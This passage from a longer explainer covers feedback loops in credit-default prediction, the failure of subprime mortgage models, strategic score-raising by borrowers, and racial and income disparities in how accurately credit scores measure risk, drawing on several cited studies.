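|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 8.4% | 9.36% |
| 3 | 9.36% | 9.74% |
| 4 | 9.74% | 9.90% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% |

At 10% the forecast is right, and retraining no longer changes it. But four of the ten points come from the prediction itself.

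The loop also widens the differences between borrowers. A group that started at 3% instead of 6% and responded to prices in the same way would settle at 5%, so the three-point gap between the two groups would grow to five points.

The figure of 0.4 is deliberately large. Duarte and Fonseca's minimum estimate of the self-fulfilling share was 13% for people with negative entries in their files. With 0.13 instead of 0.4, the forecast would settle at 6.9%.

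### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe such loops with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using model θ. In the price loop, D(θ) is a default rate of 0.06 + 0.4θ. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error for one borrower, z. Here the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment.

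A model θ* is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own use produces:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ*).

A model θ° is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ° = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A lender can check stability by retraining on its latest data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to establish because the lender would have to know what data every other possible model would have produced (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

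In the price loop, the expected squared error is

p(θ)(1 − p(θ)) + (p(θ) − θ)² = 0.06 + 0.28θ + 0.2θ².

| Forecast | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0.060 |
| 6% | 8.4% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.124 |

The stable forecast is 10%, but the optimal forecast is zero, which gives the lender the smallest average error even though 6% of borrowers then default.

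### Why calibration and accuracy can mislead

As in the earlier example with two self-confirming forecasts, a lender that compares its forecasts with its results will find nothing wrong at 10%. But that comparison doesn't show how many of the same people would default if their loans cost less.

The lender could find out by varying the price at random. If it charged half the group as if their risk were 5% and the other half as if it were 15%, then 8% and 12% would default. Dividing that four-point difference by the ten-point difference in assumed risk recovers the 0.4. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest a related remedy, predicting default separately for each interest rate. A lender can do this with its own records, but a credit bureau can't, because credit files omit interest rates.

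Accuracy is misleading for a different reason. The zero forecast has the smallest error because it keeps the price low, which prevents some defaults and makes outcomes easier to predict. But the lender would lose money, since the price would cover no defaults. If the price covers exactly the predicted risk, the lender breaks even only at a forecast of 10%. Below that, defaults exceed the forecast, and above it a rival can profitably charge less. Competing lenders could therefore end up at 10% even if they all understood the loop, and someone would have to subsidise the loans to prevent the extra defaults.

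In this example, the more accurate forecast is also better for borrowers, but only because most of them repay. Suppose a riskier group defaults at a rate of 0.6 + 0.3θ. The stable forecast is about 86%, with an expected squared error of 0.122. If the lender instead predicted that everyone would default and charged accordingly, the error would fall to 0.100, but the default rate would rise to 90%. So Duarte and Fonseca's argument that a company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to prevent defaults doesn't extend to groups where most people default. Such groups exist among loan applicants, since 66% of the people Monedo approved at random fell seriously behind on payments.

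An optimal model can also exaggerate the difference between two groups. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same mathematics can describe borrowers. Suppose two equally large groups would default at rates of 30% and 70% if forecasts had no influence, and each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% moves the actual rate 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 25% and 75%, and both are correct. The optimal forecasts are about 17% and 83%, but the actual rates are then about 23% and 77%. The optimal forecasts reduce the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, despite being wrong for both groups, because they push the groups' actual rates further apart.

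### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units, measured by the "earth mover's distance" (the smallest average shift that would turn one dataset into the other). The other two quantities describe the loss function. γ is its minimum curvature, which reflects how firmly the data determine the best model, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the data or the model change. In words, retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model compared with how firmly they determine the next one.

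Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so this factor is 0.4 in the price loop. The forecast starts 4 points from the stable value of 10%, and the gap shrinks to 1.6 points, then 0.64, then 0.26. If each point of predicted risk instead added 1.2 points to the default rate, the forecast would rise from 6% to 13%, 22% and 32%, with a larger increase each round.

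The theorem also limits the distance between stable and optimal models to at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A stable model is therefore close to optimal when predictions barely affect outcomes. In the price loop, the limit is 0.4 and the actual distance is only 0.1, yet the squared error is 50% higher at the stable forecast than at the optimal one.

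Sudden jumps in borrowers' responses break the condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the distribution map isn't continuous. In the earlier example where forecasts of 14% and 25% could both come true, 11 of every 100 borrowers defaulted only if the lender charged them more than $900. A lender that starts with a forecast of 18% charges about $878 and settles at 14%, while one that starts at 19% charges about $938 and settles at 25%, so a one-point difference at the start becomes a permanent difference of 11 points. Jumps like this matter less when borrowers differ, because a small change in price or cutoff then affects only a few of them.

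Retraining can also make a lender alternate between two policies indefinitely. Suppose a lender phones borrowers with payment reminders when their predicted default risk is above 10%, and the calls cut their default rate from 20% to 5%. After a year of calls, the retrained model predicts 5%, so the lender stops calling. The default rate returns to 20%, and after the next retraining the lender starts calling again. Fybish and Susnjak call such forecasts self-negating, because the action they prompt prevents the predicted outcome. Comparing forecasts with results would make the model look badly wrong every year, even when the calls had prevented most of the defaults.

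Smaller updates can help. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent result by Farina and Perdomo about "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss ends up about as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a lender updates its model with such a method, a random choice among all the models it has used is approximately stable, however the data change in response. In the reminder example, if the lender adjusted its forecast slightly after each result, the forecast would hover around 10%. The lender would make calls about two-thirds of the time, and defaults would average 10%.

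This takes many rounds of retraining, and a lender can complete only a few. A standard score predicts default over two years, so the lender must wait two years to see each model's results. Even the price loop, which converges, would need about six years to come within 0.3 points of its stable forecast, and the economy would probably change in the meantime.

The original framework also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Credit files violate this assumption because a default stays in the file for seven years, and people who apply today still have entries that an older model helped to cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss "stateful" versions, in which the population's past state also affects the data, and these describe lending better. The basic theorem also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. *Performative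 Prediction with Selective Labels* drops this assumption.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

A lender estimates default rates from a limited number of loans, so each new forecast contains some random error. When forecasts influence whether borrowers default, that error affects the next set of borrowers. If a forecast is too high by chance, the lender charges more, more people default, and the next forecast is too high as well.

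*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works out how much uncertainty this retraining adds. It splits the error in each new model into chance error from that model's own data and error inherited from the previous model. Ordinary statistical formulas include only the chance error.

Inherited error is small in the price loop. With 1,000 loans per round and a true default rate near 10%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Inherited error raises this to 1.04, so a 95% range based on sampling error alone contains the stable forecast about 93% of the time. With a stronger response, where true risk is 0.02 + 0.8θ, the stable forecast is still 10%, but a range calculated the same way contains it only about 76% of the time.

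Gao and colleagues use lending as one motivating example, but they test their method on a simulated population, on education data with simulated feedback, and on a system that chooses between language models. In all three, conventional ranges could miss the stable model much more often than they should. To correct the ranges, the method has to estimate how the data respond to the model, so it makes small, deliberate changes to the policy. A lender would have to vary prices or cutoffs slightly at random, as in the pricing experiment above.

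### How selling mortgages changed what lenders checked

Lenders can also change their own behaviour in response to what a model measures. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines American subprime mortgages during a period when lenders increasingly sold them to investors, a practice known as securitisation. The share of subprime loans that were securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006.

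Investors could see the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and a few other recorded facts, but not whether the borrower's job was at risk or an appraiser had inflated the value of the house. Finding out such things takes time and money, and a lender that sells the loan earns no more for knowing them. Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders therefore stopped collecting this information and approved people they would previously have refused. It would be as if the whole subprime market had replaced the loan officer who asked about work with a model that approved everyone with the same file.

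The study covers about 2.9 million securitised loans for home purchases. It first tests whether lenders came to rely more on recorded information. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and 50% by 2006. Interest rates among people with the same score also became more alike, about three times as fast for scores below 600 as for higher ones.

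Rajan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of their loans. It used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and how fully the borrower had documented their income and assets to predict default within two years. They used this model, unchanged, to predict defaults on later loans.

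| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The actual default rate doubled, but the predicted rate fell by more than a third, partly because borrowers' average credit score had risen from 611 to 636.

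The model's shortfall was largest among borrowers for whom unrecorded information had probably mattered most. For 2006 loans, it was about a third smaller among borrowers whose scores were 70 points higher. Rajan and colleagues also fitted separate models for borrowers with and without full documentation of their income and assets, and refitted both for each new year of loans. The two models did equally badly in 2001 and 2002, but for 2006 loans the shortfall was 20.1 points among borrowers with little documentation and 9.8 among those with full documentation.

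As a check, the model was fitted to 1997 and 1998 loans with little documentation and used to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999. The 1999 loans were then added to predict defaults in 2000. The predictions were off by less than one percentage point in both years, which suggests that the model's failure wasn't simply a result of predicting the future.

Regularly refitting the model on all loans up to the previous year reduced the shortfall from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans. Real lenders would have done worse, because the full two-year results for 2004 loans weren't available until the end of 2006, so nobody could have used them to price a loan in 2005. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007.

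Falling house prices explain part of the failure. When Rajan and colleagues gave the retrained model each state's actual change in house prices over the two years after the loan, the shortfall fell to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and 6.1 for 2006 loans. House prices can't explain the errors for 2001 to 2004 loans as easily, because prices nationally were still rising in the two years after those loans.

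Other changes can also make default models fail. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) examined millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that banks kept. Both logistic regression and machine-learning models were often very inaccurate when they predicted defaults on loans from other years. This continued after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think this is mainly because the relationship between what lenders record at the start of a loan and what later happens to the borrower changes with the economy. Training on a mix of good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but did little to stabilise a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

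Their results show that a default model can fail without securitisation, but they don't explain why the 2001 to 2006 errors were so much larger for borrowers with little documentation. Lenders' weaker checks remain a good explanation for that pattern. It is harder to say how much of the overall failure the weaker checks caused, because the data cover only loans that lenders sold and don't show how much each lender was selling. Subprime lending also changed in many other ways over the same years.

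The 2015 journal version of *The failure of models that predict failure* puts more emphasis on lenders' incentive to make loans that look good on the characteristics investors see. This makes the problem a case of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship can break down once people adapt to policies based on it. More data from the same period wouldn't have helped, because the old loans came from lenders that still had a reason to check borrowers' other characteristics.

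### How borrowers respond to scores

Borrowers have their own reasons to adapt. They can pay down a card before applying for a loan, become an authorised user on a relative's credit card, or buy a product that promises to raise their score. Some of these actions make people safer borrowers, while others mainly change the number. The invented scorecard doesn't distinguish between them:

| Borrower's action | Score | Predicted default risk | Effect on the borrower's finances |
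|---|---|---|---|
| Spends less for several months and pays $1,000 off a card | 608 → 644 | 14.2% → 8.3% | Total debt falls by $1,000 |
| Borrows $1,000 from a relative and pays it onto the card | 608 → 644 | 14.2% → 8.3% | Total debt stays the same |
| With a first account two years old, joins a parent's 12-year-old card account | 644 → 692 | 8.3% → 3.9% | Little change, unless the parent's card is a useful reserve |

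The borrower who owes a relative would now pass the 638-point cutoff of a lender that needs at least 91% of such borrowers to repay. If the borrower's true risk of default is still 14.2%, the lender would lose money on average on such loans.

Score-raising products differ in the same way. A service that adds phone or rent payments to a thin file gives lenders real information about how someone pays bills. The information is one-sided if the service reports only on-time payments, or if people sign up only when it will raise their score. A credit-builder loan also adds real payments, but it can strain a borrower's budget, as it did for some people in the St. Louis experiment.

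Fybish and Susnjak distinguish two kinds of change in data. In a covariate shift, people's features change but the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. If people who lower their card balances become as safe as those who always had low balances, the old model still predicts their defaults correctly. In a concept shift, the relationship itself changes. If people lower their balances without becoming less likely to default, a low balance becomes a weaker sign that someone will repay, and the model has to give it less weight.

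Retraining corrects a score's average prediction but makes some borrowers pay for the risk of others. Suppose 800 people have had low card utilisation for years and default at a rate of 5%, while another 200 move their debts off their cards just before applying and default at a rate of 14%. A retrained model that uses only current utilisation predicts a default rate of 6.8% for all 1,000. Loans priced on that prediction charge the 800 too much and the 200 still too little.

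Perdomo and colleagues simulated this kind of behaviour with real credit data. In each round, a lender fits a logistic regression, and applicants respond by changing features such as their number of open credit lines, but not their age. Their chance of defaulting stays the same. Applicants weigh the benefit of a better score against the cost of changing each feature, which leads them to

x′ = x − εθ,

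where x is the original feature, θ is its weight in predicting default, and ε is larger when the feature is cheaper to change. If retraining reduces a feature's weight, applicants have less reason to change it, which is one way such a loop can settle down.

The simulation leaves out much of what makes this behaviour unfair in practice. Every applicant changes a given feature by the same amount, so all scores improve equally and their ranking stays the same. Not all real borrowers have a relative who can lend them $1,000 or add them to an old account, and many don't know that either would help. People with these advantages therefore move ahead of others who are equally likely to repay.

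There is limited evidence about how common such behaviour is. Rajan and colleagues tested whether it could explain why the subprime default models failed. If borrowers had temporarily raised their scores before applying, their scores should have dropped soon after they got the loan. In a separate dataset that followed scores over time, drops within a year were more common among people with high scores, but the default model had failed worst for people with low scores. Borrowers with little documentation were no more likely to see a drop than those with full documentation. Temporary score-raising is therefore unlikely to explain the models' errors, though the test doesn't show that the practice was rare.

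A drop in a borrower's credit score after the loan doesn't prove that anyone was trying to mislead the lender. Many of the online platform borrowers whose score gains soon disappeared may have intended to reduce their debts. It is more useful for a lender to know whether the improvement lasts and whether defaults fall with it. The student-loan borrowers who received messages about their FICO scores made fewer late payments, which is evidence of a real improvement.

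Trended data help lenders tell the difference, because they show whether a balance has been low for two years or only since last month. In the example with 1,000 people, a model with this information could predict 5% for the 800 and 14% for the 200. Borrowers could respond by paying down their cards earlier, but hiding a debt for two years is much harder than hiding it for a month, and most people could keep their balances low that long only by borrowing less.

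## How accurately scores measure risk in different groups

A retrained score can be accurate for borrowers overall but inaccurate for some groups. Average scores may differ between groups, people with equal scores may default at different rates depending on their group, and the score may distinguish good risks from bad ones more accurately in one group than in another. Each of these differences needs its own test. A gap in average scores doesn't show that the score is wrong, because one group may actually miss more payments.

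### Differences in average scores

Credit files don't record race, so much of the earlier research relied on the Federal Reserve's 2003 sample or guessed people's race from where they lived. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to census responses and federal tax returns for more than 25 million Americans. The census responses included self-reported race. The tax returns showed people's income and, for those born between 1978 and 1985, their parents' income. The bureau records were snapshots taken every four years from 2004 to 2020, each with a VantageScore 4.0.

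| Group | Average score in 2020 | At least 90 days late on a debt or bill in the four years to age 30 | At least 90 days late within four years of scoring 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 641 | not given | 51% |
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |

The gap between Black and white people is wider at the median, where the score is 604 for Black people and 743 for white people. Lenders usually call a VantageScore above 660 prime and one of 600 or below subprime.

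Scores also vary with family background and hometown. Among people born between 1978 and 1985, those from the poorest fifth of families averaged 630 and those from the richest fifth averaged 740. Black people still scored 75 points lower on average than white people whose parents had the same income. White people from families at the 25th percentile of income averaged 719 if they grew up in Brooklyn and 629 if they grew up in Indianapolis.

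The credit score gap between Black and white people was 95 points at age 25 and 92 points at age 60. Those figures compare different generations in the same year, but individuals' scores also change slowly. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 scores. The difference between the second and fourth fifths was 134 points in 2008 and still 122 points in 2020, although most negative entries drop off a credit file after seven years.

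Being shut out of the credit system altogether doesn't explain these gaps. By age 30, 94% of Black people had a credit file, compared with 91% of the whole population, and they had about 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for white people.

### Unpaid bills in early adulthood

To find out what lowers Black people's scores, Bakker and colleagues gave more weight to Black people whose files resembled white people's, matching on one set of characteristics after another. They then measured how much of the 2008 score gap disappeared. Matching on authorised-user accounts, which let someone benefit from a relative's card history, removed 12% of the gap. The age and type of a person's first account removed another 1%, and late payments, collections and bankruptcies removed a further 65%.

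Most of these early delinquencies weren't on loans. Among Black 30-year-olds, 36% had a recent non-medical bill in collection, usually for a phone, television, electricity or gas, and 24% had a medical bill in collection. Smaller shares had fallen seriously behind on a credit card (15%), a student loan (14%) or a car loan (10%). The sums were often small. About 35% of Black and 11% of white 30-year-olds had a utility bill in collection, and the average amounts owed were $984 and $787, according to the study's *Online Appendix*.

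### How much income and wealth explain

Black people earn less than white people on average, but Bakker and colleagues found that income explains only a small part of the difference in delinquency between the two groups. A person one percentile higher in the income distribution was 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall seriously behind on payments. Black and white people in the study were about 16 percentiles apart, so income explains about 5.5 points of a 37-point gap, or 15%. Accounting for the exact path of each person's income over five years raised this share to 19%. Adding survey data on wealth, which covered only about 7,200 people, raised it to 33%. Bakker and colleagues conclude that income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps by race, parental income and hometown.

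The researchers say "at most" because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them repay, and the calculation attributes the effect of those advantages to income. But errors in measuring income and wealth lower the estimate. Annual income doesn't show a month without pay, and people often report their savings inaccurately. When the researchers used income up to 2020 instead of 2008, it explained 32% of the same early gap in delinquency. They suggest that later income reflects traits that also help people repay. It may also be a better measure of what a family can draw on in a bad month, in which case the upper limit is less certain.

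Delinquency gaps also remain among high earners. Among about 4,100 people who earned more than $300,000 in each of five years, Black people were 37 percentage points more likely than white people to have fallen seriously behind on payments, the same gap as in the whole sample. Among 232,000 people who earned more than $100,000 every year, the gap was 22 points. The second figure is more reliable because the group is larger, and it suggests that the gap is narrower among people with steady, fairly high incomes but doesn't disappear.

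Childhood surroundings seem to matter more, at least for differences between places. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families moved to the same kind of place at different ages. Each extra year in a county where the delinquency rate was one percentage point lower reduced a child's own chance of delinquency as an adult by about 0.02 percentage points. Over a whole childhood, this adds up to about half the difference between hometowns. Comparing siblings who moved together gave almost the same result, so differences between families who moved early and those who moved late are a less likely explanation. Moves after about age 25 had no such effect, so differences in how local lenders treat adults can't explain the pattern.

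### Unequal delinquency at equal scores

Bakker and colleagues also checked how many people with the same score in 2016 had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments by 2020. Among those with a score of 650, 61% of Black people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people had. Compared with white borrowers, the score therefore understated the risk of Black borrowers and overstated the risk of Asian borrowers. It also understated the risk of people from poorer families compared with richer ones. At a score of 650, 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43% from the richest fifth.

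Using race to correct this error would widen the gap in average scores between Black and white people from about 100 points to about 130. The law forbids such a score, but the calculation shows that the existing gap doesn't come from overstating Black borrowers' risk.

These delinquency rates are high because they count any debt or bill, including a phone bill in collection, over four years. They don't predict how often people with a score of 650 would fail to repay a new loan, because a person may keep paying a mortgage while leaving a utility bill unpaid. But the pattern held when the researchers used other definitions of delinquency, and when they made their own predictions from the credit files. It was strongest among people in their early to mid-twenties, whose missed payments were only beginning to affect their scores. It weakened by age 30 and then stayed about the same.

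Among people with no serious delinquency between 2016 and 2020, Black people had started with scores 75 points lower than white people's, and Hispanic people with scores 36 points lower. Some had older blemishes on their credit records, but a gap remained among people with none. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, 25-year-old Black people with spotless records before and after that age scored over 30 points lower than white people with similar records. By middle age, that gap had shrunk by more than half.

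A score can put reliable members of one group at a disadvantage even if it is perfectly calibrated. For example, a score might have two levels, with 10% of people at 700 and 40% of people at 600 defaulting in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 700 | 40 | 80 |
| People at 600 | 60 | 20 |
| Repayers at 700 | 36 | 72 |
| Repayers at 600 | 36 | 12 |
| Average score of all repayers | 650 | 686 |

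Half of A's repayers have the low score, compared with one in seven of B's. The score treats equally risky people equally, but it doesn't distinguish the people at 600 who will repay from those who won't, and more of A's members are at 600. Bakker and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that when groups default at different rates, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated and also give both groups' repayers the same average score, and both groups' defaulters the same average score. Lenders could narrow the gap among repayers by finding information that distinguishes them from defaulters with the same score, but not by recalibrating the score.

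### VantageScore's finding of no bias

In 2022, VantageScore reported that its score was calibrated across racial and ethnic groups. According to Bakker and colleagues, VantageScore's analysis used credit records from 2014 to 2016 and inferred each person's race from the racial make-up of their ZIP code. When Bakker and colleagues applied this method to their own data, the gap they had found between groups disappeared. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how to measure race, and self-reported race is the better measure.

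Comparing ZIP codes understates the gap between Black and white borrowers because most neighbourhoods are mixed. Suppose that 61% of Black people and 47% of white people with a certain score fall behind, wherever they live. In an area that is 70% Black and 30% white, 56.8% of people with that score will fall behind. In an area that is 10% Black and 90% white, 48.4% will. The gap between the areas is about 8 points, instead of the 14 between the groups. Mixing would shrink the gap but not remove it, so another difference between neighbourhoods, or between the people who choose them, must offset the rest.

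VantageScore's statistical test also makes small differences hard to detect. The company's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) describes a test that divides scores into 17 bands and compares a group's default rate in each band with that of the whole population. The test calculates a chi-square statistic for each band, which is larger when a difference is harder to attribute to chance, and the company reports bias if any band exceeds 8.844. The usual threshold for a single comparison is 3.84. VantageScore's is higher because 17 comparisons give 17 chances of a false alarm, but it can miss a modest difference that appears in many bands.

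No band's statistic exceeded 8.844. But in the credit card results for Black consumers, four of the 17 statistics exceeded 3.84, when chance would produce about one. The 17 statistics add up to 37.0. If the bands are independent, chance would produce a total above 27.6 only 5% of the time. Black consumers' total for first mortgages, 34.8, is also above 27.6, while both totals for Hispanic consumers are below it. VantageScore's published figures therefore suggest that default rates differed somewhat for Black consumers, even with race inferred from ZIP codes. The statistics don't show how large the difference was or whether Black consumers' default rates were higher or lower.

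An assessment of 15 million credit files by VantageScore (2023) also found no bias. It measured performance from June 2020 to June 2022, when pandemic relief kept many missed payments out of the files, so it is a poor test of whether scores match people's underlying risk.

### Less precise scores for disadvantaged applicants

An imprecise score can lead lenders to deny credit to reliable people even if it is calibrated. Take two groups of 100 applicants. In each, 50 people have a 10% chance of default and 50 have a 40% chance. People in the first group have long credit files, and their scores distinguish the two halves. People in the second group have thin files, and their scores all indicate a 25% risk. Both sets of scores are calibrated, and the groups are equally risky on average. A lender that breaks even at a 20% default rate lends to the safer half of the first group and to nobody in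 the second. Of the 50 safer applicants it rejects in the second group, 45 would have repaid.

An imprecise score can also increase lending. If the lender could accept a 30% default rate, it would approve everyone in the second group but still only half of the first. A noisy score therefore reduces a group's access to credit mainly when the group's average risk is above the level that lenders accept.

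Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how precisely credit scores predict risk among American mortgage applicants, using TransUnion records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They identified applications from mortgage lenders' hard inquiries and treated an applicant as refused if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. Because refused applicants had no new mortgage to track, they checked whether each applicant, approved or refused, fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one of these loans.

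VantageScore 3.0's AUC, a measure of how accurately it ranks applicants by risk, was 7% lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for applicants in the lowest quarter of incomes. Blattner and Nelson inferred race from names and addresses, and used a credit bureau's estimates of income. Both measures matched applicants' own reports fairly well in a separate mortgage dataset, and random errors in them would tend to hide a difference between groups rather than create one.

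The researchers then tested whether a better model could reduce the difference in accuracy between groups. They trained logistic regressions and machine-learning models on about 365,000 applicants, first together and then separately by group. They also tried giving the groups equal weight in training. None of this did much to narrow the gap. Differences in credit files, such as fewer accounts, shorter histories, past defaults and less variety in types of loan, explained about half of it. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults on file. Some of their missed payments may have gone unreported, or their later defaults may have been harder to predict.

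Blattner and Nelson also built a model of mortgage lending to estimate the effects of this imprecision. Banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities, so the researchers used the extra borrowers approved at those times to measure the risk of applicants near the cutoff. They estimated that the random error in scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In the model, making scores equally precise for every group would cut the gaps between groups in approval rates and in how often lenders made the wrong decision by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who were worth lending to but had been refused.

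The estimate comes from a simplified model that leaves out interest rates, assumes that risk and error follow normal distributions, and holds each group's true risk fixed. The model also doesn't specify where the missing information would come from. Blattner and Nelson point out that unequal access to credit leads to unequal credit files later, which they call "credit score hysteresis". If so, lending feedback affects how much lenders can learn from a person's score, as well as whether the score goes up or down.

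Random error can also make a score look miscalibrated. Suppose true reliability, measured in score points, averages 620 in one group and 720 in another, with a standard deviation of 80 in each. The score adds random error with a standard deviation of 40. Among people who score 670, the error is more likely to have raised the scores of those from the first group and lowered the scores of those from the second. Their true reliability averages 660 and 680 respectively, which on the invented scorecard means default risks of 6.5% and 4.7%. The score therefore understates the risk of the lower-scoring group, as Bakker and colleagues found, although nothing in it favours either group.

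Blattner and Nelson found miscalibration of this kind among their mortgage applicants and used simulations to show that noise alone could produce it. Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the paper as finding none among mortgage applicants, and suggest that mortgage lenders' own checks may remove some of the difference in the wider population. The 14-point gap between Black and white people at a score of 650 is therefore a poor guide to how often each group's mortgages go bad.

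### Misclassified borrowers and errors in files

Albanesi and Vamossy found that misclassification was worst at the low end of the scale. According to their model, 22% of people with conventional subprime scores behaved like near-prime borrowers, and 15% behaved like deep-subprime borrowers. Default rates were 22% for near-prime, 44% for subprime and 68% for deep-subprime borrowers, so a misclassified borrower could be charged as if they were twice as risky as they are. These errors affect groups with lower scores more because more of their members are at the low end. A better model could correct some of the errors, but Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that it would make scores more accurate for everyone without making them equally accurate across groups.

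A scoring model can't correct errors in a credit file. But if only about 5% of consumers have seriously damaging errors, as the Federal Trade Commission estimated, errors can't explain much of the gap in average scores between Black and white people. If 10% of Black people and no white people had errors that lowered their scores by 100 points, correcting every error would narrow a 98-point gap by only 10 points.

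A person's score can also depend on which bureau's file is used. VantageScore applies the same formula to all three bureaus' data, so one person's scores differ only because the files do. In its 2023 assessment, 81% of people had three scores within 20 points of each other, and 94% had them within 40. For the other 19%, the choice of bureau could change the score by 20 points or more, which on the invented scorecard changes the odds of default by a factor of at least 1.4. Not all of these differences are errors, since lenders may report to one bureau and not another. VantageScore didn't break the differences down by race or income, so we can't tell from them whether incomplete files are more common in some groups.

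### When delinquency depends on the terms of credit

Calibration tests compare a score with what borrowers did, but what they did may depend on how lenders treated them. Suppose two groups with a score of 650 would both have a delinquency rate of 47% on the same terms. Car dealers charge one group more, and its delinquency rate rises to 50%. A calibration test would show that the score understated that group's risk by three percentage points. That would accurately describe what happened, but it would be wrong to conclude that the group was less reliable to begin with. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the *Online Appendix* and leave it to future research.

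Lenders' use of the score can't easily explain the 14-point difference between Black and white people, because the people being compared have the same score. If lenders looked only at the score, both groups would get the same terms. For credit terms to create the gap, lenders would have to treat people with equal scores differently, or the same terms would have to harm one group more. The second is plausible, since someone with less in savings is more likely to miss a payment when credit costs more.

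There is some evidence of unequal treatment. In the Federal Reserve's household survey, Black borrowers paid interest rates about 2.3 percentage points higher on car loans than white borrowers with similar incomes, but no higher on credit cards. The survey doesn't include credit scores, so lower scores probably explain part of the difference. Bakker and colleagues cite a study by Butler, Mayer and Weston in which car lenders approved Black and Hispanic applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with similar credit records. Effects of this size seem too small to explain most of a 14-point gap, especially since car loans make up a small part of early delinquencies.

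Unequal loan terms also distort the comparison of people who repaid. A borrower who defaulted on an expensive loan but would have repaid a cheaper one counts as a defaulter. If this happens more often to Black borrowers, the 75-point gap among people who repaid leaves out some of the borrowers whom unequal terms hurt most.

### How much of the gap lending feedback can explain

The early unpaid bills limit how much of the gap in average scores lenders' earlier decisions can explain. Phone and utility companies generally offer everyone the same terms, and the government sets the terms of most student loans without using a credit score, so a low score can't have made most of these debts more expensive. Many of the missed payments also came before the person had borrowed much from a bank.

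A lack of credit could cause some missed payments, because someone without a card can't use one to pay a phone bill when money is short. Black cardholders in the household survey had total card limits about $8,000 lower than white cardholders with similar income, wealth, age and recent payment record. Lower limits also affect the score directly, because the same debt takes up a larger share of a lower limit. Black and white people in the study by Bakker and colleagues had roughly similar card debts, but in 2020 Black people were using 46% of their limits and white people 29%.

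If Duarte and Fonseca's 13% estimate of the self-fulfilling share applied to the whole 37-point gap in delinquency at age 30, low scores would account for roughly five points of the gap. The true figure could be higher, because 13% is a minimum. It could also be lower, because the estimate comes from people who already had a blemish on their credit record, and a low score can't have caused a first missed payment that happened before the person had a score.

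The gap between groups is about as large at age 60 as at 25. This is evidence against strong amplification, since the gap should grow with age if every round of lending widened it. Feedback could still keep the gap from closing, because old delinquencies drop out of the file and scores should recover if nothing replaces them. In *Credit Access in the United States*, a set of slides commenting on the study, Bogan asks whether the gaps persist because of people's starting conditions or because credit markets amplify them. To answer that, researchers would need to follow people with equally bad early records who later, by chance, got different access to credit.

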